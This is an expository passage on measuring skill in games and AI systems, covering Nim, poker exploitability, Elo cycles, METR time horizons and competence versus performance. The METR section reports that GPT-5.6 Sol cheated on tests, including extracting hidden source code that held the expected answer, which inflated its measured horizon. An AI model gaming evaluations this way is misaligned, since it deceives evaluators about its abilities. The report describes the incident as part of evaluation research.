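Riis later asked whether the networks could represent perfect play at all. He considered networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, whose size grows only moderately as the board grows. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that circuits of this kind cannot compute parity for inputs of every size, so no such design can judge every Nim position on every board from the current position alone.

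The theorem does not explain the failure with seven heaps, because it concerns boards that grow without limit, and Zhou and Riis had used a network that reads the board one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. For heaps of at most 13 counters, such a network only has to track the nim-sum so far, which has 16 possible values, and the size of the current heap, which has 14. Even a small network can store the resulting 224 combinations, so the difficulty was in learning the rule rather than storing it.

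Riis presented the theorem in 2024 as an explanation of the experiments. A more careful version from February 2026, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, states that the theorem does not determine what networks can learn in practice. It describes three ways around the limit. The simplest is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one.

Suppose a player has just left heaps of 2, 5 and 7, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. Only one heap has changed, so the new nim-sum depends only on 7 and 4. In binary these are 111 and 100, which differ in the twos and ones columns. The player has to flip the digits in those two columns in some other heap, and can do so by reducing the 2 (010) to 1 (001). The player doesn't need to look at the heap of 5, and comparing 7 with 4 would be just as short with a thousand heaps.

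In *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, a network given only the current position stayed near chance, while one also given the previous position could learn to return the nim-sum to zero. The method requires that the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it can maintain a winning position but does not find the first winning move from an arbitrary one. In Riis's own experiments, providing two positions helped, but he does not claim that training will always succeed.

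### Difficulty is relative to the learner

Like the trained program, people do not usually discover the nim-sum by playing. They read about it or somebody teaches them. A conventional program of a few lines also plays Nim perfectly once a programmer has written the rule into it. The important difference is therefore between players who know the rule and players who must work it out from the results of games, not between people and machines. A fair comparison with the trained program would use people who had played thousands of games but did not know about binary numbers.

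Difficulty therefore depends on what a player already knows, how it learns and how it searches. Blunder potential doesn't reflect these differences, because a position has the same blunder potential for every player. The checkmate that Leela missed was hard to find for a search that favors the moves its network rates highly, and easy for one that checks every reply. People can also differ in which positions they find harder. Stronger players misplayed some chess positions more often than weaker players did.

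This weakens the inference that a player who missed a move a beginner could have found understands less than a beginner. The beginner may know one thing that the player doesn't, while lacking much else that the player knows. The mistake can still be evidence of a wider gap, and in a solved game one can measure that gap by testing the player on every related position. Leela's errors in four-piece endgames were scattered and rare, and mostly disappeared with more search, so a single error is weak evidence about how well it understands those endgames. The seven-heap Nim program chose moves almost at random in all kinds of positions, which is strong evidence that it had not learned the principle of the game at all.

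## How to rank players who all fall short of perfect play

Two chess programs can both be far from perfect while one beats the other in nine games out of ten. Imperfect players can therefore be better or worse than one another, but ranking them requires a measure. Four are common:

- *Results against a population*: the average score against a given group of opponents. Elo ratings summarise such results.
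- *Average loss against perfect play*: how much the player's moves worsen the minimax value on average.
- *Exploitability*: how much the player loses against the opponent best suited to beat it.
- *Difficulty at half success*: how hard a task has to be before the player fails it half the time.

A grandmaster would almost certainly do better than a beginner on all four measures. The ranking of strong players can depend on which measure is used, and even a children's game shows why.

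### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a population of opponents plays rock 60 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 per cent each.

Someone who always plays paper against this population wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 20 per cent, which earns 0.4 a round. The optimal policy is to choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, which earns 0 on average against any opponent, including this population. But the player who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

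A player can also compromise by playing paper in a fraction q of the rounds and choosing at random in the rest. This earns 0.4q against the population and has an exploitability of q.

| Policy | Average result against the population | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.4 | 1 |
| Paper in half the rounds, otherwise random | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always random | 0 | 0 |
| The population's own mix | 0 | 0.4 |

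The two measures rank the first three policies in opposite orders. The paper player is the best of them if the opponents never change their habits, but soon becomes the worst if they learn. The population's own mix earns no more than random play and is easier to exploit, so it isn't the better choice in either case.

All four policies also break even against the optimal player, who never exploits a weakness. So, at least in this game, breaking even against a perfect opponent does not prove that a player is perfect.

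### Average loss against perfect play

In games like chess and checkers, one can compare a player's moves with perfect play directly. Over T decisions, the average loss is

L = (1/T) × the sum of (V before the move − V after the move),

where V is the minimax value from that player's point of view. Turning a win into a draw costs 1, and turning a win into a loss costs 2. A player who makes one mistake of each kind in 300 decisions has an average loss of 0.01.

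This measure can also rank players differently from their results. In the small game near the start of this report, White could choose Left, which loses against the correct reply, or Middle or Right, which both secure at least a draw. Suppose 80 per cent of opponents answer Left with the losing reply, and 30 per cent answer Middle with a losing reply. Left then averages 0.6, Middle 0.3 and Right 0. A player who always chooses Left blunders in every game but gets the best results, much like a chess player who sets unsound traps for beginners.

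Measuring the average loss requires knowing minimax values, which are unknown for most chess positions. Chess websites often report an average loss per move estimated by an engine instead.

Adding the same number to every Elo rating doesn't change the results they predict, so the scale has no fixed reference point. In a solved game, perfect play can provide one. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) does this for Hex by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. A program rated −200 on this scale would score about 24 per cent against perfect play.

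### Poker programs and a tailored opponent

Exploitability matters most in games with hidden information, such as poker. In heads-up Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and share up to five face-up cards. Over four rounds of betting, a player can match a bet, raise it, or fold and give up the pot. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other player must put in half as much. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet, while in the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips.

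In 2016, the best programs for the no-limit version each solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. These programs were very evenly matched. In every match between the top three at that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how much such programs would lose to an opponent designed to beat them. Their opponent works as follows:

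1. It starts by treating all the private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it looks up how likely the program was to act that way with each possible hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain, on the assumption that nobody will raise again.

Suppose the program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones. When it bets, the probability that its hand is strong is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. Suppose also that the tailored opponent can beat only the weak hands, the pot contains 4 big blinds, and staying in costs 1. The opponent stays in because it expects to gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 big blinds.

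The table shows the largest loss that Lisý and Bowling measured for each program. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because they give up a whole big blind in half the hands and half of one in the others.

| Player | Loss to the tailored opponent, in big blinds per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 |
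| Act1 2016 | 3.30 |
| Always folding | 0.75 |

Against an opponent tailored to them, the programs that finished second and third in the competition lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Much of the loss came from the programs treating different hands as identical when the opponent could tell them apart.

Ranking by exploitability alone would put always folding above all of these programs, which is strange as a judgment of skill because a player who always folds loses to everyone, while the programs beat most opponents. The tailored opponent could also look up what the program would do with every hand the program might hold, which nobody can do at a poker table. Ordinary results are a better guide to how a player usually does, since exploitability measures only the worst case.

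The two measures also seem to disagree about Slumbot and Act1. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the tailored opponent. However, each loss in the table is only a lower bound, because the tailored opponent looks just one action ahead and a better one might win more. Another program distinguished all hands but used only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those sizes, the tailored opponent lost to it by 0.54 big blinds per hand, while the best possible opponent under the same restriction would have won 0.09. Act1 could therefore still be more exploitable than Slumbot.

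These programs are now at least ten years old. In 2017, a group that included Lisý and Bowling presented DeepStack, which recalculates its strategy during each hand, and the same kind of tailored opponent failed to beat it.

Limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with more than 10¹⁶⁰ in the no-limit version. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that the limit game was "essentially weakly solved", with "essentially" added because the paper's strategy is still very slightly exploitable. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, the strategy loses less than 0.001 big blinds per game to the opponent best suited to beat it. After a lifetime of games against that opponent, it would still be ahead by luck about one time in twenty.

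### Where cycles are most common

If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no ranking can put each player above everyone it usually beats. Rock, paper and scissors form such a cycle. The same happens in Go, where the program that traps KataGo's rings usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats a human beginner, and the beginner usually beats that program.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that many games contain enormous cycles. The proof uses the early moves of a game as a code. For example, each program in a set of Go programs could begin with a different pattern of stones, by which the others can recognise it. Each program has a list of the programs it should beat, and loses on purpose to the rest. Any pattern of wins and losses is then possible, including a cycle through the whole set. If each player can send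 n bits of information before the result is settled, there can be 2ⁿ such programs, rounded down. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 programs. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play strategies like these. Their proof shows that cycles exist, but not that real players often meet them, so the researchers also propose the Game of Skill hypothesis, that cycles are most common in the middle of the range of skill and become rarer towards the top and the bottom. If skill is the height and the number of cycles is the width, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

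A perfect player never loses a match in which it plays each side once, so it cannot belong to a cycle, in which every member beats one member and loses to another. A player who loses to everyone cannot belong to one either. Between these extremes, players can be about equally strong but have different styles, and some styles do well against others. For example, one chess player may be good at attacking and another at defending, and each will have opponents who suit them.

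Czarnecki and colleagues report this shape in all nine games they tested. *JiangJun* (2023) supports it with more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which cycles were most pronounced among players with middling ratings. However, the study fitted a type of curve that always has a single peak, so the peak's position is better evidence than the curve's shape.

At the top of this picture, skill means closeness to perfect play, not just a high rating. KataGo has a very high rating, but it belongs to a cycle of players, each beating the next, that includes a beginner. It must therefore be further from the top than its ordinary results suggest.

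### When Elo ratings mislead

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even result for each pairing, even though each pairing always has the same winner. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) therefore concludes that Elo has no predictive power in this game.

Ratings also depend on who else takes part, so they can change even when nobody plays any better or worse. Suppose a second player who always chooses scissors joins the group. Rock now beats two of its three opponents and paper beats only one, so rock gets the highest rating and paper the lowest. By the formula, rock is then the favourite against paper, although it loses to paper every time.

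Elo can go wrong even when there is no cycle, because it assumes that advantages add up in a particular way. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55 per cent of games, B beats C in 52 per cent and A beats C in 90 per cent. By the Elo formula, A should be 35 points above B, and B 14 points above C. A lead of 49 points over C would give A only 57 per cent of the games, but A actually wins 90 per cent. If all pairs play equally often, the best-fitting ratings spread the error over the three matches:

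| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 67% |
| B against C | 52% | 64% |
| A against C | 90% | 78% |

The ratings still rank the players correctly, but every prediction is off by 12 percentage points. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that many real games are like this. It reports that researchers regard chess and Go as having few cycles and StarCraft II as having many.

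Elo is therefore most reliable for players who meet many different opponents in a game with few cycles, as tournament chess players do. It is least reliable for a small group of programs, near-copies of the same program, and opponents who have trained to beat one particular player.

### Ranking by difficulty

One can rank players who have never met by giving them the same tasks. Each player will usually succeed at easy tasks and fail at hard ones, and one can compare the difficulty at which they go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. By the formula based on blunder potential, for example, amateurs blunder in half of positions with a potential of about 0.94, and top players blunder in half of positions with a potential of about 0.99.

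A common way to describe the change is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. If t measures the difficulty of a task, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the difficulty at which the player succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. If k = 1, the player succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks of difficulty h/4 and 20 per cent of tasks of difficulty 4h. This is the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents, so a task of difficulty 10h is like an opponent rated 400 points above the player.

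A single value of h can hide important differences. Suppose difficulty is the time a human needs for the task, and two players have the following invented curves.

| Player | h | k | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 8 hours | Longest task with 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 0.5 | 80% | 41% | 15 minutes |
| B | 2 hours | 2 | 98% | 6% | 1 hour |

Player A sometimes manages very hard tasks and sometimes fails easy ones, while player B is reliable up to its limit. A ranks higher if players have to succeed in half their attempts, but B ranks higher if they have to succeed in 80 per cent. Someone who thinks failing easy tasks is a sign of missing understanding would probably prefer B.

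### METR's time horizons

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts need to complete it, which it usually estimates by paying people to attempt the task and averaging the times of the successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to the model's results predicts that it will succeed half the time.

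Every model fails some of these tasks, but the models' horizons differ greatly. The figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except for Claude Mythos Preview, where they come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
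| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore systematic, which cannot be seen from a single number such as a three-hour horizon. A horizon of that length does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every three-hour task, or that it can work unsupervised for three hours.

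The time horizons are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Similarly, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

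It can also be unclear what counts as success. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

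Critics' main objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and says the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The testers are new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who knows it well, which makes the horizons look longer.

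OpenAI's internal results suggest that these differences matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two results would reach 50 per cent at a little over two hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do. But OpenAI's tasks and its ways of judging success differ from METR's, so the gap shows that a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the model, not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

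*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

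### Why a mastered game stops measuring skill

METR needed longer tasks because the best models had begun to solve nearly everything in the old collection. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much harder a task the model could manage. The interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who said that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20.

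This follows from the logistic curve, on which a task contributes to the estimate of h in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the player's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent, but only about 0.01 when P is 99 per cent. About 25 tasks that a player solves 99 per cent of the time therefore provide as much information as one task that the player solves half the time. Tasks that the player fails 99 per cent of the time are just as uninformative.

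The same thing happens in games. Adults who know noughts and crosses always draw, so we would learn nothing about their ability from a tournament. Checkers is also a draw with perfect play. Suppose one player loses to a perfect opponent once in 100 games and another once in 1,000, and both draw all the others. The first makes ten times as many losing mistakes, but their Elo ratings would differ by only about three points. In a 100-game match against the perfect opponent, the weaker player would have more than a one-in-three chance of not losing a single game.

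In 2015, a new strategy for limit hold'em came so close to perfect play that Eric Jackson, who wrote the poker program Slumbot, thought further work on the game would be pointless, according to Marginal Revolution's *Have game theorists plus computers cracked the game of poker?* (2015). No later program could improve on its exploitability by more than a thousandth of a big blind per game.

Players who have mastered a game can still be ranked on other measures. No opponent can exploit random play in rock-paper-scissors, but a player who notices an opponent's habits can win more. Two perfect chess players could differ in how many weaker opponents they tempt into mistakes, or in how much calculation they need. Each comparison depends on someone falling short, either by making mistakes or by taking more time than necessary.

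Harder tasks can raise a test's ceiling, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least 50 dollars an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars, and few experienced programmers could spare a month for it. Chess and Go players have not yet reached such a ceiling, because even the strongest programs still make mistakes that a better opponent could punish. We can still distinguish a strong player from a stronger one in these games only because players make mistakes, so the games' complexity does not make those mistakes meaningless.

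## Whether human and machine mistakes are judged alike

An Elo rating counts a lost game the same way whether a human or a program lost it, but people often explain the two losses differently. In November 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, played a match in Bonn against the program Deep Fritz. In the second game, he made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move, which a beginner could have seen. Kramnik said afterwards that he had checked the line repeatedly and could not explain what had happened, and hardly anyone concluded that he did not understand checkmate. Yet when the Go program KataGo loses a ring of stones that a beginner would have saved, many people conclude that it fails to understand something basic about Go.

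This difference may be justified, because Kramnik's mistake happened once and KataGo's recurs in many games. It may also come from a habit of excusing people but not programs. Deciding between these possibilities requires separating what a player can do from what it does on one occasion.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. A player's competence is what it can do in principle, and its performance is what it does under particular conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Native English speakers make performance errors when they say "I swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim", or when they lose track of sentences with many nested clauses because their working memory is small. Someone who has never learned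 Mandarin fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

Changing the test can help show whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from something that prevents its use. When psychologists showed babies an object that seemed to float, the babies stared at it for longer than at a supported one, apparently because they had expected it to fall. This suggests that babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak would have been.

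Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Taken literally, this definition is too generous for chess, because with unlimited time the short minimax program described earlier would count as fully competent, and so would any patient person with enough paper to work through the moves. The definition is useful for games only if the conditions are ones the player could realistically face, such as an extra hour on the clock.

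### Chess experts and the familiar solution

In 2008, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed how a position can keep chess players from using an ability they have. They asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position with two forced checkmates, a famous pattern that takes five moves and a less familiar one that takes three. Many experts found the famous pattern and never saw the quicker mate. When the psychologists changed the position slightly so that the famous pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move mate.

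The familiar solution made the experts perform about as well as players three standard deviations (roughly 600 Elo points) weaker. The effect was smaller among the very best players. In another experiment, players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the first.

The changed position still required the same three-move mate, so it tested the ability that the experts had seemed to lack. David Wu's edits to KataGo's positions are weaker evidence, because they removed the ring that KataGo has trouble with. KataGo evaluated the edited positions more accurately, but that doesn't show that it already understood rings.

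Kramnik's mistake is harder to explain. The chess journalist Alexander Roshal suggested that Kramnik missed the mate because its pattern, a queen on h7 supported by a knight on f8, is extremely rare. If so, other grandmasters should overlook this pattern more often than ordinary mates in one, which could be tested with a set of such positions. If Kramnik had a momentary lapse, the pattern should make no difference.

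### The dispute over human reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over similar excuses for mistakes in reasoning. In one well-known test, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or only A.

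The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He held that the standards of good reasoning come from systematizing people's intuitions. A theory of people's reasoning competence has to predict those same intuitions, so it must agree with the standards. On this view, mistakes come from something other than the competence itself, such as a lapse in applying it, a lack of education, or an experimenter who used the wrong standard.

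The first step of this argument fails for chess, because the rules determine a position's minimax value (whether it is a draw, for example) regardless of anyone's intuitions. A player's competence can therefore fall short of perfect play, and evidence is needed to tell whether a given mistake comes from limited competence or a lapse in performance.

In *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the textbook answer on some problems, while on others ability made little difference. Hitchcock (2000), in a review for the journal *Informal Logic*, describes an earlier study in which Stanovich and West gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test. Scores had modest but clear correlations in five of the six pairs of tests. Some of the mistakes were therefore not random, because if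 all of them were, a person's score on one test should not predict the score on another.

Correlations like these don't prove that people lack competence, because some people may slip more often than others. Suppose everyone knows all the answers, but half slip on 10 per cent of questions and the other half on 30 per cent. Their scores on two 20-question tests would still correlate at about 0.57. The observed link with intelligence is also weak. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations between intelligence and a range of reasoning tasks at 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring these figures shows that differences in intelligence account for only 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

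Stanovich and West also evaluated the standards by comparing the answers of more and less able people. If more able people tend to give the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the textbook is right. But this kind of evidence can mislead. In a few of the chess endgames that Anderson and colleagues examined, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

Stanovich lists four explanations that critics have offered for mistakes in reasoning tests. Each has a possible counterpart in games.

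| Explanation | Possible case |
|---|---|
| A momentary lapse | Kramnik overlooks a mate in one |
| A task beyond the player's capacity | A person misses the checkers win that takes 279 plies |
| The wrong standard of correctness | Fans call AlphaStar's surplus workers wasteful, though they may have paid off in its league |
| A different understanding of the task | KataGo passes in a game that two humans would have agreed it had won |

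The first two explanations are possible causes of the player's mistake, while the last two are reasons to doubt that it was a mistake.

### Comparisons under matched conditions

Firestone thinks researchers should compare people and machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants. He reviews several apparent differences between people and image-recognition programs that shrank once researchers had dealt with the differences in conditions. They did this in three ways:

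- *They gave the machine human limits.* Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. One group looked for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly often called them dogs.
- *They gave people the machine's limits.* Some programs confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but these programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
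- *They gave each its own version of the task.* People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a certain size they suddenly fail. Programs declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected to suit people. On patches selected to suit programs, the programs failed suddenly as well.

Other differences remain even when the comparison is fair. One group trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes are the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. Poor human eyesight cannot explain why people did better, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks. Firestone therefore regards this as a real difference between people and this type of network,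 which was common in the 2010s.

KataGo's trouble with rings of stones resembles this case. Both KataGo and a beginner see the whole board and answer with a single move. The main difference in their conditions is that researchers can train an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, but not against a frozen copy of a person.

### Human-centred bias

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against anthropofabulation, his term for judging animals or machines by an exaggerated picture of human ability. Researchers who study animal minds have made this mistake by testing children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind plexiglass. They overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance did not depend on such help.

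Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they call the networks slow learners. DeepMind's AlphaGo practised on more than 100 million games, while Lee Sedol, the Go champion it defeated in 2016, could not have played more than 50,000. But critics may undercount human experience. At ten to twelve images a second, a baby who handles a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from many angles, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner would therefore count tens of thousands of examples in what people would ordinarily consider one.

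This defence works better for toys than for Go. Even if Lee had replayed each of 50,000 games a hundred times in his mind, he would have reached only five million, a twentieth of AlphaGo's total. Buckner claims only that some popular arguments against the idea that networks think as people do are based on unfair comparisons. He does not claim to show that the idea is true.

The same bias can affect tests of grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a network before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring people's slips. It considers forgiving some of the network's mistakes or counting the human mistakes as well. For games, either remedy would be fairer than excusing Kramnik but condemning a program for a similar one-off mistake.

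Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers usually apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. They readily explain away a model's successes but take its failures at face value. Three kinds of obstacle can cause a failure without a lack of competence:

- *Irrelevant demands of the task.* Researchers tested whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave the two sentences than when a question asked which was better.
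- *Too little computation.* A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can first write out intermediate steps.
- *Interference.* Small networks that learn a form of addition can contain a general method for it while memorised answers still interfere with the output.

People and models may also get different preparation. In one study, people did better than models on complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

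It isn't always clear which demands are irrelevant. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the task is to change MNO in the same way. Some models matched people on such puzzles but did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general skill with analogies. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which those models did badly. This defense works only if counting is not part of the skill in question.

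Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, which is to deny that a program has an ability because its method differs from the human one. A network with a general method for addition can add, even if no person uses it, while a huge table of memorised sums cannot handle sums it doesn't contain. By this standard, AlphaStar's unusual style is not a fault in itself.

### AlphaStar's speed and view of the map

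Unmatched conditions can also make a program look better than it is. When an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, many viewers thought it had won through inhuman speed and precision. Korzekwa (2019) examined this complaint in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress.

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. By that measure, the professional player MaNa appears to have been faster than AlphaStar in their second game.

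| Actions per minute | MaNa | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the game | 270 | 180 |
| Highest rate over five seconds | 615 | 495 |

But MaNa reached his highest rate early in the game, when he switched rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its highest rate in battle, while giving precise commands that required exact timing. Korzekwa also looked at 15 games between professionals. Their highest rates in battle were mostly between 200 and 350, and he found none that clearly exceeded 450. In five games against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 in battle 14 times and 500 six times. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the games, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought.

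The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an action. Holding down a key to produce soldiers may register as dozens of actions in a moment, while a careful click on one unit in a crowd registers as one. AlphaStar also received a list of units with their locations and gave orders by coordinates instead of using a mouse, so it never clicked on the wrong thing. A limit on actions per minute therefore cannot by itself make the contest equal. The later version that played on the official server could issue at most 22 commands in any five seconds, according to Vinyals and colleagues, but the game may count one command as up to three actions.

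The view of the map caused a similar problem. In its ten victories, AlphaStar could see everything on the map that the rules did not hide, while people see one screen at a time. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to move its view around as people do. Korzekwa offers three possible explanations for the loss. The new restriction may have been too hard for AlphaStar. This version may have had too little training, since it had trained only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and agents at that stage had lost 94 per cent of their practice games against those agents. Or AlphaStar may always have had obvious weaknesses, which MaNa had now found. One game was not enough to tell which explanation was right. DeepMind could have found out by training two versions for the same length of time, one with the restriction and one without, and having MaNa play each many times.

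Korzekwa found that the rate never went above 380 actions per minute in ladder games that players attributed to the later AlphaStar. That version still trapped its own units and repeated failing plans. The 2018 version may have had some of these faults too, but its greater speed could make up for them.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

A 2025 dispute about language models raised the question of whether a test measures reasoning or the ability to write out a long answer. That June, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.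 The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacks of blocks, and groups of people crossing a river in a small boat.

Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Neither kind solved any of the large puzzles. Shojaee's group concluded that reasoning models face the same fundamental limits as ordinary ones but reach them at larger puzzle sizes.

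*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the study had confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out a long answer. The models had to list every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have counted as correct. The comment also argued that a long solution does not make a puzzle hard, and that researchers should accept other kinds of answer, such as a short program that generates the moves.

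Even without an output limit, small errors would produce a collapse, for example if a model had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right and never corrected an error.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is equally accurate at every move, but its score falls nearly to zero because a single error makes the whole solution wrong. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to write down the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi without touching the disks.

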